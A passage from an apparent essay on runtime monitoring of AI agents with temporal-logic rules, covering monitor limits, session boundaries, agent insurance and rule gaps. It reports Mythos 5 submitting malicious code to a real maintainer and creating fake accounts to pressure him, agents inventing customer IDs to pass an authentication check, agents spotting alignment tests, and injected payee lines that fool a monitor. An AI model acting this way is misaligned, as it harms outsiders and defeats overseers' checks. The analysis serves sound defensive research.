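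An expert can check a template once for everyone who uses it, so templates probably prevent mistakes like a missing "always". The user still has to trust that the template means what its name suggests. A menu entry such as "deletion only after approval" doesn't show whether one approval covers every later deletion. A user whose rule fits none of the templates may also choose the closest one and not notice the difference.

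### Proving consequences

A solver can check all possible runs, which no set of examples can do. The company might use one to check whether a run with two charges can satisfy the card formula. For the faulty version, the solver would return a run such as "charge, charge, email". For the version that looks backwards, it would prove that no run with two charges satisfies the formula. Existing tools can also report when a run satisfies a formula only because the situation the formula covers never arose, which would expose the missing box in the deletion rule.

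These checks don't catch every misreading. The faulty card formula passes the second kind of check, since the run does contain a charge. Somebody also has to write each consequence as a formula, and may repeat the original misunderstanding there. If a writer thinks "eventually" means "the first time" in both formulas, the proof may succeed and appear to confirm the mistake. Greenman and colleagues similarly warn that a tool comparing a system with its specification finds no counterexample if both are wrong in the same way.

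To check a formal rule, it helps to state simpler consequences that should follow from it, and to have someone other than the rule's writer formalise them. "The agent never charges the card twice" is easier to formalise correctly than "the agent charges the card exactly once", and a customer-service manager could suggest it without knowing any logic. A solver can then check whether the rule implies these consequences, but it won't check any that nobody thought to state.

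## What a monitor can decide about an unbounded history

Even with a formula that its owner has checked and approved, a monitor may be unable to reach a verdict on an unfinished run, because it has only the steps so far. An agent that processes a company's invoices may run for years. Some rules allow a definite verdict on a partial history and others never do. Checking some rules also requires a record that grows for as long as the agent works.

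### Safety and liveness

Take two rules for the invoice agent. One is the payee rule, "never pay an unknown payee", and the other is "eventually report every error":

`□ ( error → ◇ report )`

If the agent pays an unknown payee at step 40, it has broken the payee rule, and nothing it does later can change that. If an error occurs at step 40 and the agent has not reported it by step 4,000, the agent could still report it at step 4,001.

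The payee rule is a *safety property* and the reporting rule is a *liveness property*. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard definition of liveness and set it beside a definition of safety. They treat a property P as a set of infinite runs. Let σ be an infinite run, σᵢ its first i steps, α any finite run and β any infinite continuation. Then

`safety: if σ ∉ P, there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β`

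`liveness: for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P`

Every violation of a safety property happens at some identifiable step, and no continuation can undo it. Any unfinished run can still be continued in a way that satisfies a liveness property.

Many rules combine safety and liveness requirements. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the rule that an agent must charge a card exactly once combines the liveness property `◇ charge` with the safety property `□ ( charge → ¬ ● ◆ charge )`. A monitor can therefore report a second charge as soon as it happens, but it cannot report a missing charge while the agent may still make it.

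### Three verdicts

A monitor that can answer only "yes" or "no" has to guess when a run is unfinished. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three verdicts:

- *violated*, if no continuation of the run satisfies the rule;
- *satisfied*, if every continuation satisfies it;
- *undecided*, in all other cases.

One of their examples forbids a certain event until a program has started properly. A similar rule for an agent is "make no payment until the customer has proved their identity", or `¬payment U identified`. The table compares this rule with the other two.

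| Run so far | No payment until identified | Never pay an unknown payee | Eventually report every error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the inbox | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Customer proves identity | Satisfied | Undecided | Undecided |
| Agent pays a known payee before the customer proves identity | Violated | Undecided | Undecided |
| Customer proves identity, agent pays an unknown payee | Satisfied | Violated | Undecided |
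| Customer proves identity, error occurs, agent reports it | Satisfied | Undecided | Undecided |

The identity rule can receive any of the three verdicts. The payee rule remains undecided even after ten thousand correct payments, because the next one could go to a stranger. For a rule like this, a monitor's report of no violation means only that none has occurred so far.

The reporting rule is undecided in every row, and a longer run would not change that. After any finite log, the agent could still satisfy the rule by reporting everything from then on, or violate it by making one more error and never reporting it. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, give the same argument for the rule that every request must eventually be acknowledged. They conclude that no monitor restricted to definite verdicts will ever be useful for that rule.

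### Who declares the run over

A finished run is easier to judge. *VIGIL* decides prohibitions and preconditions on the trace so far, and open obligations when the run ends. This works well for an agent that books one flight and stops, but the invoice agent's run has no such end point, so somebody has to choose one.

Suppose the agent makes an error at every odd hour and reports it an hour later. If the company closes the log at noon, the agent has reported every error. If it closes the log at one o'clock, the last error has no report and the agent has broken the rule, even though it behaves the same way in both cases. Amjad and colleagues make the point with a flashing light. A rule that the light must be on infinitely often seems to fail whenever observation stops while the light is off.

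Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, compare several logics for runs that stop partway. A "weak" logic gives an unfinished run the benefit of the doubt, and a "strong" one does not. A third logic treats the log as complete. Applied to the reporting rule, they give these verdicts:

| Log when it stops | Weak | Log treated as complete | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
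| Error, then report | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Report, then error | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The weak logic passes every log under this rule and the strong one fails every log, so neither verdict gives any information about the agent. Bauer and colleagues propose splitting "undecided" into "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated", depending on whether the log so far satisfies the rule. This is more informative. An undecided safety rule is always "presumably satisfied", but the presumption for the reporting rule still changes every hour.

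Whoever decides when to close the log can therefore decide the verdict. A company that archives its log just after each batch of reports will have a perfect record in every archived file. The verdict then depends on the filing schedule, which is irrelevant to how the agent behaved. Alpern and Schneider treat a program that stops as repeating its final state forever, so an error still unreported at that point stays unreported. This convention is sensible for an agent that has been switched off, but an agent waiting for its next email may have produced the same log and could still report the error.

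A deadline removes most of the difficulty. "Report every error within an hour" is a safety property, because it is violated once an hour passes without a report. *VIGIL*'s policy language can require a response within a set number of events, but this works less well if the agent stalls after an error. If only three more events occur, a five-event deadline never arrives. A deadline in clock time avoids that problem, provided the monitor checks the clock even when the agent does nothing. Either kind of deadline needs a reason, as the 24-hour limit on consent does.

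### Why a fixed number of states is not enough

Even a rule whose violations are immediately apparent can require more memory than a monitor has. Suppose a shop sells one product at one price, and its rule is that refunds never exceed purchases. This is a safety property, because the first excess refund violates it, but no machine with a fixed number of states can enforce it.

Suppose a machine has n states and is given n + 1 runs, with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n purchases. There are more runs than states, so at least two runs, with i and j purchases (i < j), must end in the same state. If j refunds are then added to both, the rule allows all of them after j purchases, but after i purchases, refund number i + 1 breaks the rule. The machine gives the same verdicts in both cases because it starts from the same state and reads the same refunds. It must therefore either flag a refund that the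 rule allows or miss one that the rule forbids.

A monitor with three states, for zero, one, and "two or more" outstanding purchases, is in the same state after two purchases as after three. If it then allows three refunds, a customer who bought two items can get a refund for a third they never bought. If it allows only two, a customer who bought three items can't return them all.

Temporal logic without data has the same limit. Bauer and colleagues show how to turn any such formula into a finite-state monitor, so no formula built only from the propositions *purchase* and *refund* can express the shop's rule.

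Many useful rules stay within the limit. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for a well-known collection of specifications from practice, and almost every monitor had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. A cap on retries also needs only a few states. *VIGIL* tested skill bundles, which are packages of instructions and tools for agents, and found that one of NVIDIA's did not limit how often an agent could resubmit a failed job to a GPU cluster. NVIDIA acknowledged the cost problem. The paper calls the missing rule a liveness specification, but "at most three retries" is a safety property, and a four-state machine can enforce it by counting from zero to three.

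### Counters, stacks and names

A monitor with a counter can easily check the refund rule. It adds one for each purchase, subtracts one for each refund and reports a violation if the count falls below zero. A counter on a real computer also has a maximum value, so the proof still applies in principle, but 20 bits are enough for a million purchases, and a 64-bit counter can reach about 18 billion billion.

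Some rules depend on the order of events as well as their number. Suppose an agent gives sub-agent A temporary access to a database, A passes access on to sub-agent B, and the rule is that whoever received access last must return it first. A counter can't detect a violation, because it records two grants and two returns in either order. A *stack* stores the names in order and allows only the latest one to be removed, so a monitor that uses one can detect when A returns access before B. The stack grows with the depth of delegation.

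First-order logic, which adds "for every account p" to the formula, lets a monitor connect events that concern the same object. If every refund names the purchase it reverses, and no two purchases share a number, the shop can write

`□ ∀x ( refund(x) → ◆ purchase(x) ∧ ¬ ● ◆ refund(x) )`

The formula requires each refund to follow the purchase it names and allows only one refund per purchase. Refunds can then never outnumber purchases, even though the monitor does not count either. The formula is also stricter than a counter, which would let an agent refund one purchase twice and another not at all. But the monitor must store the identifying number of every purchase not yet refunded.

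The payee rule has the same problem. With 20 possible accounts, the monitor must distinguish 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of known and unknown payees, since any two combinations differ in at least one account that the agent may pay in one case but not in the other. In practice the monitor stores a list of at most 20 names. The list grows only as fast as the number of payees, but it grows without limit if the company keeps finding new suppliers.

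### Time windows

The usual remedy is to let events expire, as in the 24-hour consent rule that Kekatos and colleagues tested:

`□ ∀x ( export(x) → ◆[0,24h] consent(x) )`

Their log also includes a second consent, which makes exports permissible again:

| Hour | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Consent | |
| 12 | Export | No violation |
| 48 | Export | Violation |
| 50 | Consent again | |
| 60 | Export | No violation |

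Kekatos and colleagues describe the rule as requiring consent "less than 24 h old", but their interval includes its endpoint, so an export exactly 24 hours after the consent would pass.

The window also saves memory. If 500 different customers give consent each day, a monitor without the window stores 182,500 entries after a year, while one with it stores only about 500 at any time. How much it saves depends on how many events fall inside the window. If a million customers consented on the same day, the monitor would have to store a million entries until the next day.

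Windows can also limit how often something happens. Another of Kekatos and colleagues' rules allows an agent to operate a device no more than twice within six hours. MonPoly flags the third operation in a log with operations at hours 0, 2 and 5. But an agent that operates the device twice every seven hours can continue for years without a violation. That is probably fine if the rule is meant to prevent overheating, but limiting total wear requires counting the older operations that the window discards.

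### Choosing what to discard

A monitor can discard information if doing so wouldn't change the verdict on any possible continuation of the history. Otherwise, deleting the information changes the rule. Under the 24-hour rule, a customer's earlier consent no longer matters once the customer renews it. When the agent refunds a purchase, the monitor can delete the purchase number, provided that the shop never reuses it.

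Such changes can favour either side. When a monitor discards an old approval, the agent has to ask again, which protects the owner of the files. Under the rule that an agent may not email outsiders after it has opened a confidential file, discarding the old event has the opposite effect:

`□ ( external_email → ¬ ◆[0,30d] confidential )`

On day 31 the agent is allowed to email outsiders again, even though the file may be just as confidential as before. A company that keeps only 30 days of history for both rules makes one stricter and the other more lenient, so it needs a separate reason for each change.

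Sometimes nobody recognises the choice as one of policy. Suppose an engineer gives the payee monitor room for 1,000 accounts and has it delete the least recently used one when the list is full. The company pays its insurer once a year. The payment passes in a quiet year, but if the agent has paid a thousand other suppliers since the last premium, the monitor has deleted the insurer's account and flags the same payment. The verdict then depends on how many other suppliers the company paid, which has nothing to do with whether the insurer is a safe payee.

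The finance department could at least discuss an expiry period of 18 months. The company could also have the monitor treat expired accounts differently from accounts that never appeared, for example by asking a person to confirm an expired account but blocking one that never appeared. The monitor would then need to keep some trace of the expired accounts, perhaps in slower storage.

### Where a trajectory begins and ends

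Every past-time rule also depends on where the past begins. Suppose a shop lets its agent refund up to 500 euros to a customer without a manager's approval. A customer opens three chats on three days and gets 200 euros each time, without a manager approving any of the refunds.

| Day | Refund | Total if each chat is a trajectory | Total if the three chats are one trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | €200 | €200 | €200 |
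| Tuesday | €200 | €200 | €400 |
| Wednesday | €200 | €200 | €600, a violation |

The agent's acts pass when judged as three sessions but break the rule on Wednesday when judged as one history. The formula, the labels and the monitor can be the same in both cases. The only difference is when the monitor resets its total to zero.

The right boundary depends on what the limit is for. If the shop wants to stop customers from collecting refunds they aren't owed, the monitor should add up each customer's refunds across chats. If it wants to limit the damage from a single hijacked chat, the monitor can reset the total for each chat. The shop may want both limits. It could also replace the boundary with a window, such as 500 euros in any 30 days, so that opening a new chat doesn't get around the limit. Neither the agent nor the customer should control the boundary, because either could then split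 one large refund into several small ones.

A longer history can also make a specification easier to satisfy. If a manager approves a deletion on Monday and the agent carries it out on Tuesday, the agent satisfies `□ ( deletion → ◆ approval )` over the whole history but violates it if Tuesday is treated as a new session. When a company joins its sessions into one history, old refunds count against the agent, but old approvals count in its favour.

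Benchmarks usually limit the history by treating each recorded run as complete. When Kekatos and colleagues applied MonPoly to the STAC attacks, they counted an approval only within its own chain. They propose that future logs give each event a session identifier, which none of their three attack benchmarks records. One of their suggested protections needs this identifier because it treats a payee as trusted only if the payee was known before the session began.

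That protection would stop an attacker's account from becoming trusted during the session in which the agent first paid it. But if the monitor then accepts the full transaction list as earlier history, the account becomes trusted in the next session. If the agent's session never ends, no new supplier would ever become trusted this way. Kekatos and colleagues also propose requiring explicit confirmation for a new payee, which would give such a supplier another way to become trusted.

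### Agents with a memory

Many agents keep notes from one session to the next. Suppose an agent opens a confidential contract on Monday and saves a summary in its notes. On Tuesday it reads the notes and emails them to an outsider. A monitor that starts afresh each day finds no confidential file in Tuesday's log, so it allows the email, even though the email reveals information the rule was meant to protect.

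The company could keep the monitor's history for as long as the agent keeps its notes, but then the agent could never email an outsider again after opening one confidential file, unless somebody cleared the record. It would be more precise to attach the label *confidential* to the note itself, so that reading the note counts as opening a confidential file. The monitor can then reset every day without missing Tuesday's violation. But the labelling function needs a rule for whether a note that says only "contract received" should carry the label.

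### Agents that delegate

When an agent hands work to sub-agents, the company has to decide whether each has its own trajectory or the whole team shares one. If three sub-agents each refund 200 euros to the same customer, each stays below the 500-euro limit, but together they exceed it. A shared total solves this if all three record their refunds in the same place before the money goes out. A log of only the main agent's calls may omit the refunds.

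A shared log also raises the question of what each agent could have known. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes a team of agents that checks changes to a program. One agent runs tests, another looks for security problems, and a third, the committer, merges the change if both have cleared it. In one run, the tests pass and the result reaches the committer. A later test fails, but the committer merges the change before that result arrives.

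A monitor that reads one log for the whole team, in the order the agents sent their messages, finds the failure before the merge and would block the merge. Bollig's monitor evaluates the rule from the committer's position, using only events whose effects have reached the committer, and allows the merge. Bollig proved that the monitor always computes the verdict defined by the logic, and checked the main theorem with a proof assistant. The proof doesn't establish which history the company should use. It makes sense to judge the committer's conduct by what the committer had received, but the company needs the shared log to decide whether the team released a change that had already failed a test.

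Bollig also places a boundary inside the run. When the testing agent starts on a new version of the change, it sets its status to "pending", and the committer's rule requires

`( status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending ) S status = passed`

The rule requires the testing agent to have recorded a pass, with no failure or fresh start since. If a fresh start didn't cancel earlier passes, a pass for Monday's version could justify merging Tuesday's. The rule allows further checks after a pass, as long as none fails.

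Tracking which events each agent has heard about also takes memory, because each agent's monitor keeps a separate count for every other agent. The counts include events heard about directly or through others, and they have no upper limit. Bollig notes that in practice the lifetime of the run or a time-out limits them.

A monitor can also ignore the order of events that don't affect one another, so that two sub-agents working in parallel get the same verdict whichever comes first in the log. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) constructs such a monitor with the same three verdicts. Its size can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials as the formula gets longer, so a company would have to keep such rules very short or fix an order for its sub-agents' events in advance.

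## Behaviour that the rule writers did not foresee

The rule writers may not have foreseen an action, even when the monitor has the right formula, accurate labels and a complete history. Suppose the office manager's file agent gets a new tool that creates public links to folders. The company has rules about deletions and emails to outsiders. The agent creates a public link to the payroll folder, which deletes nothing and sends no email, so the monitor reports no violation.

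That report looks exactly like a report on conduct that the writers considered and approved. The cause is the form of the rules. An implication such as `irreversible → ◆ approval` is true whenever its first half is false, so every step without the label *irreversible* satisfies it. A set of such rules permits everything it doesn't mention. A company can reverse this default with a rule that covers every call:

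`□ ∀t ( call(t) → allowed(t) )`

Here t stands for a tool, and allowed(t) is true only for tools on a list. The monitor now flags the public link because the new tool is not on the list. It would also flag a new tool that tells the agent today's date.

### What each default costs

Suppose a share q of unlisted actions is harmful. A harmful action that goes ahead costs H on average, and wrongly blocking a harmless one costs B. The expected cost of each unlisted action is then

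`permit: q × H`

`forbid: (1 − q) × B`

so forbidding is cheaper when `q > B / (B + H)`. If a harmful action costs 10,000 euros and a wrong block costs 5 euros of staff time, forbidding is cheaper as soon as more than one unlisted action in 2,001 is harmful. If the harm is only 20 euros, the threshold is one in five. A company therefore has reason to forbid unlisted tools that can move money or publish data, and to permit those that only look up the weather. Nobody knows q for actions that nobody has foreseen, but where H is much larger than B, even a poor guess will usually give the right default.

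The calculation assumes that a blocked agent stops or asks for help, but the agent may instead look for a way around the block. A strict default can therefore also lead to conduct that the rule writers didn't foresee. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench in which a safety system blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents made up customer identifiers to get past an authentication check. This evidence comes from a single study, and Agent-C, which has the model propose another call, raised the number of tasks completed on the same benchmark.

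### Gaps in five general rules

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five generic rules that permit any action they do not cover, and their results on the STAC attacks give some idea of how many attacks this lets through. They report that 136 of the 483 chains end in an action outside all five classes, such as a change to a spam filter, a calendar change or text added to an existing document. The true number must be slightly lower, because 136 is the total number of chains whose last step the monitor failed to flag, and one of these, chain 395, ends in an ordinary deletion, which the rules do cover but the monitor allowed because of a supposed approval. The monitor flagged an earlier call in only seven of the 136.

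Forbidding every unlisted action would have caught the remaining attacks, but STAC contains only attacks, so it can't show how many harmless calendar changes the company would also have blocked.

New classes of action would not help much with R-Judge, where most of the harm is in the content of messages. The rules flagged 71 of 301 unsafe records and 44 of 270 safe ones. A flag is only weak evidence that a record is unsafe, since about 62% of flagged records are unsafe, compared with 53% of all records. Rule writers can expect bad advice and still have no proposition that detects it, so the problem here is not a lack of foresight.

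### Promises backed by a deposit

A company that expects gaps might still promise to pay for the violations its records can prove. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built such a scheme, which works as follows:

1. The agent's provider writes promises as small programs, for example that the agent will email only people on a given list. It deposits money and publishes a hash of each promise on a public ledger, so it can't change the promise unnoticed.
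2. Software records each tool call, its arguments and its result, along with any permission the user gave. The provider keeps the record and publishes hashes of it too.
3. A user who thinks the agent broke a promise files a claim and puts down a bond.
4. An independent verifier runs the promise on the record. If the agent broke the promise, the user receives a fixed sum from the deposit and gets the bond back. If not, the provider keeps the bond.

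The scheme also needs a default ruling for missing evidence. The provider has three days to produce a record that matches the hashes. If it doesn't, the verifier rules for the user. A provider therefore gains nothing by losing a log that would count against it, but a payment no longer proves that the agent did anything wrong.

Hua and colleagues cover only "objective" policies, which a program can check. These include "never send money to account 183509" but not "never send money to people I don't like". They tested the promises on AgentDojo, τ³-bench (a later version of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench) and ClawsBench (which simulates office software). For the last two, they also changed the software around the agents so that it recorded more.

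| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Caught from the original records | Caught from fuller records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93%) | Not tested |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (18%) | 164 (60%) |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%), with AgentDojo unchanged |

AgentDojo supplies 60% of the violations, so the overall figures depend heavily on it. Its promises restrict payments, emails and other messages to destinations that were in the agent's data before the attacker's text arrived, so the writers did not have to guess what the attacker would ask for. However, Hua and colleagues also mention a promise against sending one specific phishing link, which only someone who already knew the attack could write.

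On τ³-bench, most of the improvement came from an added step in which the customer approves the exact call. Hua and colleagues also changed three sentences in the shop and airline policies to tell the agents about the new tools, so better records were not the only difference. Of the 110 violations still missed, 81 depended on whether information the agent gave the customer had come from the customer or from a tool. Another 17 depended on whether the agent could handle the request at all. Answering either question requires a person or a model to interpret the conversation.

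The promises also raised false alarms on 20 of the 298 runs without a violation (6.7%), and on 22 (7.4%) with the fuller records. In 15 of those 22 runs, the user had explicitly authorised a recipient. One user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address, but the address was not on the list that the promise used.

The other seven alarms came from ambiguous policies. One promise requires the agent to read a file before sharing it outside the company. It flagged an agent that shared a file without opening it, although the user had named the file and the recipient. Another promise caps identical requests at three, because an agent that repeats itself is often stuck in a loop. It flagged an agent that had reread a document several times around a single edit. These alarms are also gaps in coverage, because the rules produced verdicts that their writers probably didn't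 intend.

"Probably" is needed because Hua and colleagues treated the majority verdict of three language models as the correct answer, and that verdict is uncertain. When two people checked 30 of the ClawsBench runs, they found five violations, only one of which the models had found. They also counted the repeated rereading as a real violation.

Hua and colleagues then looked at nine reported incidents with real agents and found a promise that might have fitted eight of them, given suitable records. They already knew what had happened, so this overstates what a rule writer would have managed beforehand. In one incident, agents working on separate tasks exchanged messages through a package repository meant for downloading software. A list of allowed destinations would not have blocked these messages, because the repository was on it. The messages would have broken a promise that the agent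 may only read from the repository, even if the promise's writer had never imagined agents communicating this way.

None of the promises covered the ninth case, in which an agent published an article attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. The record could include the text of the article, but no program in the scheme can test whether it is defamatory.

### A test that reached real people

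The most serious recent case of unforeseen conduct happened in July 2026, during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. In the worst of these, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

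AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or restricted what they could do on the internet, because such instructions had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the actions "unsanctioned", meaning that they went beyond the evaluation's intended scope. That label relies on intent rather than a written rule, and in some runs an error in the instructions even led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the scope.

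Any of the following rules would have applied if somebody had written it beforehand.

| Rule | What the labels have to settle |
|---|---|
| Attack only targets that belong to the exercise | Whether a target belongs to the exercise |
| Change nothing outside the test network | Whether a request changes anything, and whether an address is in the network |
| Create no false identities | Whether an account misrepresents who runs it |
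| Obey the terms of every website | Whether an action breaks those terms |

The rule about targets comes closest to what AISI meant, but deciding how to apply its label takes nearly all the judgment, and Mythos 5 got the label wrong. It treated the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied how firmly it kept to this interpretation. They resumed the run in a simulation, starting from the summary the model uses to remember its earlier work, and added facts that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test.

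After about four such additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered correctly, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. When it simply continued with the task, it kept attacking in every observed sample, even after 16 additions. A further section telling it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. A labelling function that relied on the agent's own view of its target could therefore get different results depending on whether it used the agent's answer to a direct question or its conduct.

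Other models would not have been reliable labellers either. Järviniemi and colleagues asked several whether the maintainer was real, and all of them sometimes gave invalid reasons for saying no. One reason was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, but many human programmers have such files in their projects too. Every clearly invalid reason favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

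A model judge that reads the agent's reasoning may be persuaded by it. Järviniemi and colleagues point to an earlier incident at Anthropic in which the company's monitor would probably have accepted Mythos 5's excuse. According to The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic said its internal systems would have immediately flagged the conduct in AISI's test. Both statements may be true, since they concern different incidents.

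The rule about the test network avoids the question of who is real:

`□ ∀h ( changes(h) → test_network(h) )`

Here h is a computer that the agent contacts. A program can fill in both labels from the type of request and a list of addresses, regardless of what the agent believes about its targets. The rule writers would not have needed to foresee fake accounts. AISI already had detailed network controls in its other evaluations. It had judged the risk of open access acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

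The labels would still have needed a default for unknown destinations. The agent sent some of its traffic through Tor, an anonymity service that conceals where traffic goes, so the monitor would have had to treat an unknown destination as one outside the network. AISI discovered the incident because its general security monitoring raised an alert about the Tor traffic, but only on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned actions. That monitoring was a crude check, not designed to catch such conduct, which nobody had expected.

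GitHub, the website that hosted the project, confirmed that some of the actions broke its existing terms of service. But a verdict on unforeseen conduct can also rest on a good reason that nobody had written down as a rule. Even without GitHub's terms, AISI's verdict would hardly be arbitrary, because the maintainer had never agreed to take part in a test and the malicious code could have harmed people who used the software.

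### Why some gaps always remain

Some philosophers and economists argue that rules will have gaps however carefully they are written. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote that general rules have an "open texture". A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but it may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't fully decided what they want. Nobody has had to weigh quiet in the park against the child's enjoyment until a child brings a toy car there.

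The rule about the test network has the same open texture. During a test, an agent might notice that a stranger's server has a dangerous flaw. Warning the stranger would break the rule, but the rule's writers may never have considered whether to forbid such a warning. A richer logic wouldn't help them, because they would first have to decide what they want the rule to require.

John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that however carefully a good person writes down their moral outlook as rules, cases will turn up in which applying the rules mechanically strikes that person as wrong. Jonathan Dancy offered an explanation in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). A feature that counts in favour of an action in one case can count for nothing, or against it, in another. A customer's request is normally a reason for an agent to act, but it is no reason if the customer wants help spying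 on a spouse. A rule writer can add an exception for spying, but on Dancy's view there may always be another to add.

*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) argues that people learn to use moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, so the cases must share some pattern. If this is right, morality could be codified in principle. But this is of little help to someone writing a specification, because people can learn a pattern that is far too complicated for anyone to write down. A language model might learn it too, which is a reason to use one as a judge in cases the rules don't cover.

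These arguments apply most strongly to a specification meant to capture acceptable conduct in general. They don't rule out codifying a shop's refund limit. If an agent has only 26 tools, as in τ-bench, the shop can go through them one at a time and decide what each may do. Rules leave far more undecided when an agent can run any command on a computer or write to anyone on the internet. For instance, Hua and colleagues' promises can require the user to approve an exact command, but can't check what the command did.

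Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield drew on the economics of contracts in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). Contracts leave things out because people can't foresee every event, describe it precisely enough or prove to a court that it happened, and because drafting takes time and money. In one of the paper's examples, a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase in its path, because the reward doesn't cover the vase. A human worker whose contract also left out the vase would walk around it, because law, custom and common sense supply the missing term.

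On this account, agreements normally have gaps, and it matters whether something sensible fills them. GitHub's terms and ordinary decency could have filled many of the gaps in AISI's instructions, but Mythos 5 applied neither. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should try to build agents that can draw on such outside norms. Until agents do so reliably, someone else has to fill the gaps afterwards.

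### Amending the rules

Defenders of formal rules can reply that a specification can start out incomplete, because its owners can amend it whenever a new case shows a gap, much as courts develop the law. Kekatos and colleagues show such a gap in their payee rule, which treats any account that has appeared in a sender or recipient field as a known payee. To each of the 403 banking runs that the rule had flagged, they added one line containing the attacker's account number, formatted like such a field. In 94% of these runs, the rule then counted the attacker as a known payee.

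They amended the labelling function so that it treats an account as trusted only if the account appears in the result of a lookup the agent itself made. The planted line then never worked, though an attacker who takes over the lookup tool could still get past the amended rule. On the original runs, the amended rule gives the same verdicts as the old one, with the same attacks caught and the same false alarms. Finding the gap in the old rule therefore took somebody who was trying to break it, and a company that tested only on its stored logs would not have noticed it.

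In July, AISI responded by requiring evaluators to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It is also adding monitoring that can block actions during a run. The new default covers kinds of conduct that have not happened yet, which a ban on fake accounts would not.

A company can estimate how much its rules have yet to meet. The statistician I. J. Good published a suitable formula in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's:

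`chance that the next action is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / actions recorded`

If 40 types of action occur only once in a log of 20,000 actions, the chance that the next action is of a new type is about 0.2%, and the chance of at least one new type in the next 50 actions is roughly 10%. These estimates assume that the future resembles the log, so they fail when the company installs a new tool or model, which is when gaps in the rules matter most. Amending the rules also takes skilled people, and Dantas and colleagues note that this effort doesn't scale to the range of areas in which companies use agents.

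When a rule changes, somebody has to decide whether the new version applies to old runs. It should not be used to decide compensation or blame for those runs. A provider could not have set aside money to compensate users under a promise that nobody had made yet. Hua and colleagues' scheme enforces this, because a provider who wants a different promise has to register a new one, and each claim refers to the promise that covered the session.

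A search for past harm, by contrast, can be useful even if nobody broke a rule. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that after the incident, AISI scanned around 40,000 old transcripts for similar conduct. But old logs may lack the information needed to apply a new rule. If they don't show whether a request changed anything, the monitor should report that it can't decide instead of passing the run.

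A new rule usually comes from one model's failure, which complicates comparisons between models. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios to test for the kind of conduct that Mythos 5 had shown. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, and none of the other six models exceeded 8%. The conduct was therefore not unique to Mythos 5, but because the scenarios test only for this conduct, the results can't be used to tell which model is most likely to do something else that nobody has thought of.

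Newer Anthropic models almost never went that far, but they were much more likely to suspect that the scenario was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement is real. An amended rule may therefore look successful because agents recognise the situation that prompted it.

### Rules for some cases and judges for the rest

If rules work well on structured records but badly on questions of meaning, a company can combine rules with case-by-case judgment. A monitor applies the rules where its labels are sufficient, and a person or a model judge decides the other cases. The judge's verdicts may be inconsistent, but they will affect fewer runs than if the judge decided every case.

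The reduction depends on which runs the judge sees. The company might send it only the runs that the monitor flagged. For 15 of the 22 false alarms in Hua and colleagues' study, the judge would only need to decide whether the user had named the recipient. It could check this in the user's message, which the attacker doesn't write. If it were always right about this, the false alarm rate would fall from 7.4% to 2.3%.

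A judge who sees only flagged runs can't find what the monitor missed. On R-Judge, the five generic rules left 230 of the 301 unsafe records unflagged. The judge would have to read all 456 unflagged records, 80% of the benchmark, to find them. When the harm depends mostly on meaning, the monitor saves the judge little work, and most verdicts will still depend on the judge.

Anthropic used a mixed scheme to search its own transcripts for incidents. A program first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the program selected. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. This is reassuring about agents that reached the internet, but Claude read only the transcripts that the program selected, so the search could not find harm that left no signs of internet access.

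Whoever decides what to leave to rules and what to leave to judges therefore has a good deal of discretion. Hua and colleagues decided which policies were objective in their study. In practice the provider would write the promises, and it has money at stake. A provider whose agent often misleads customers could classify honesty as subjective, promise only that the agent will never exceed a payment cap, and so have an excellent record of keeping its promises.

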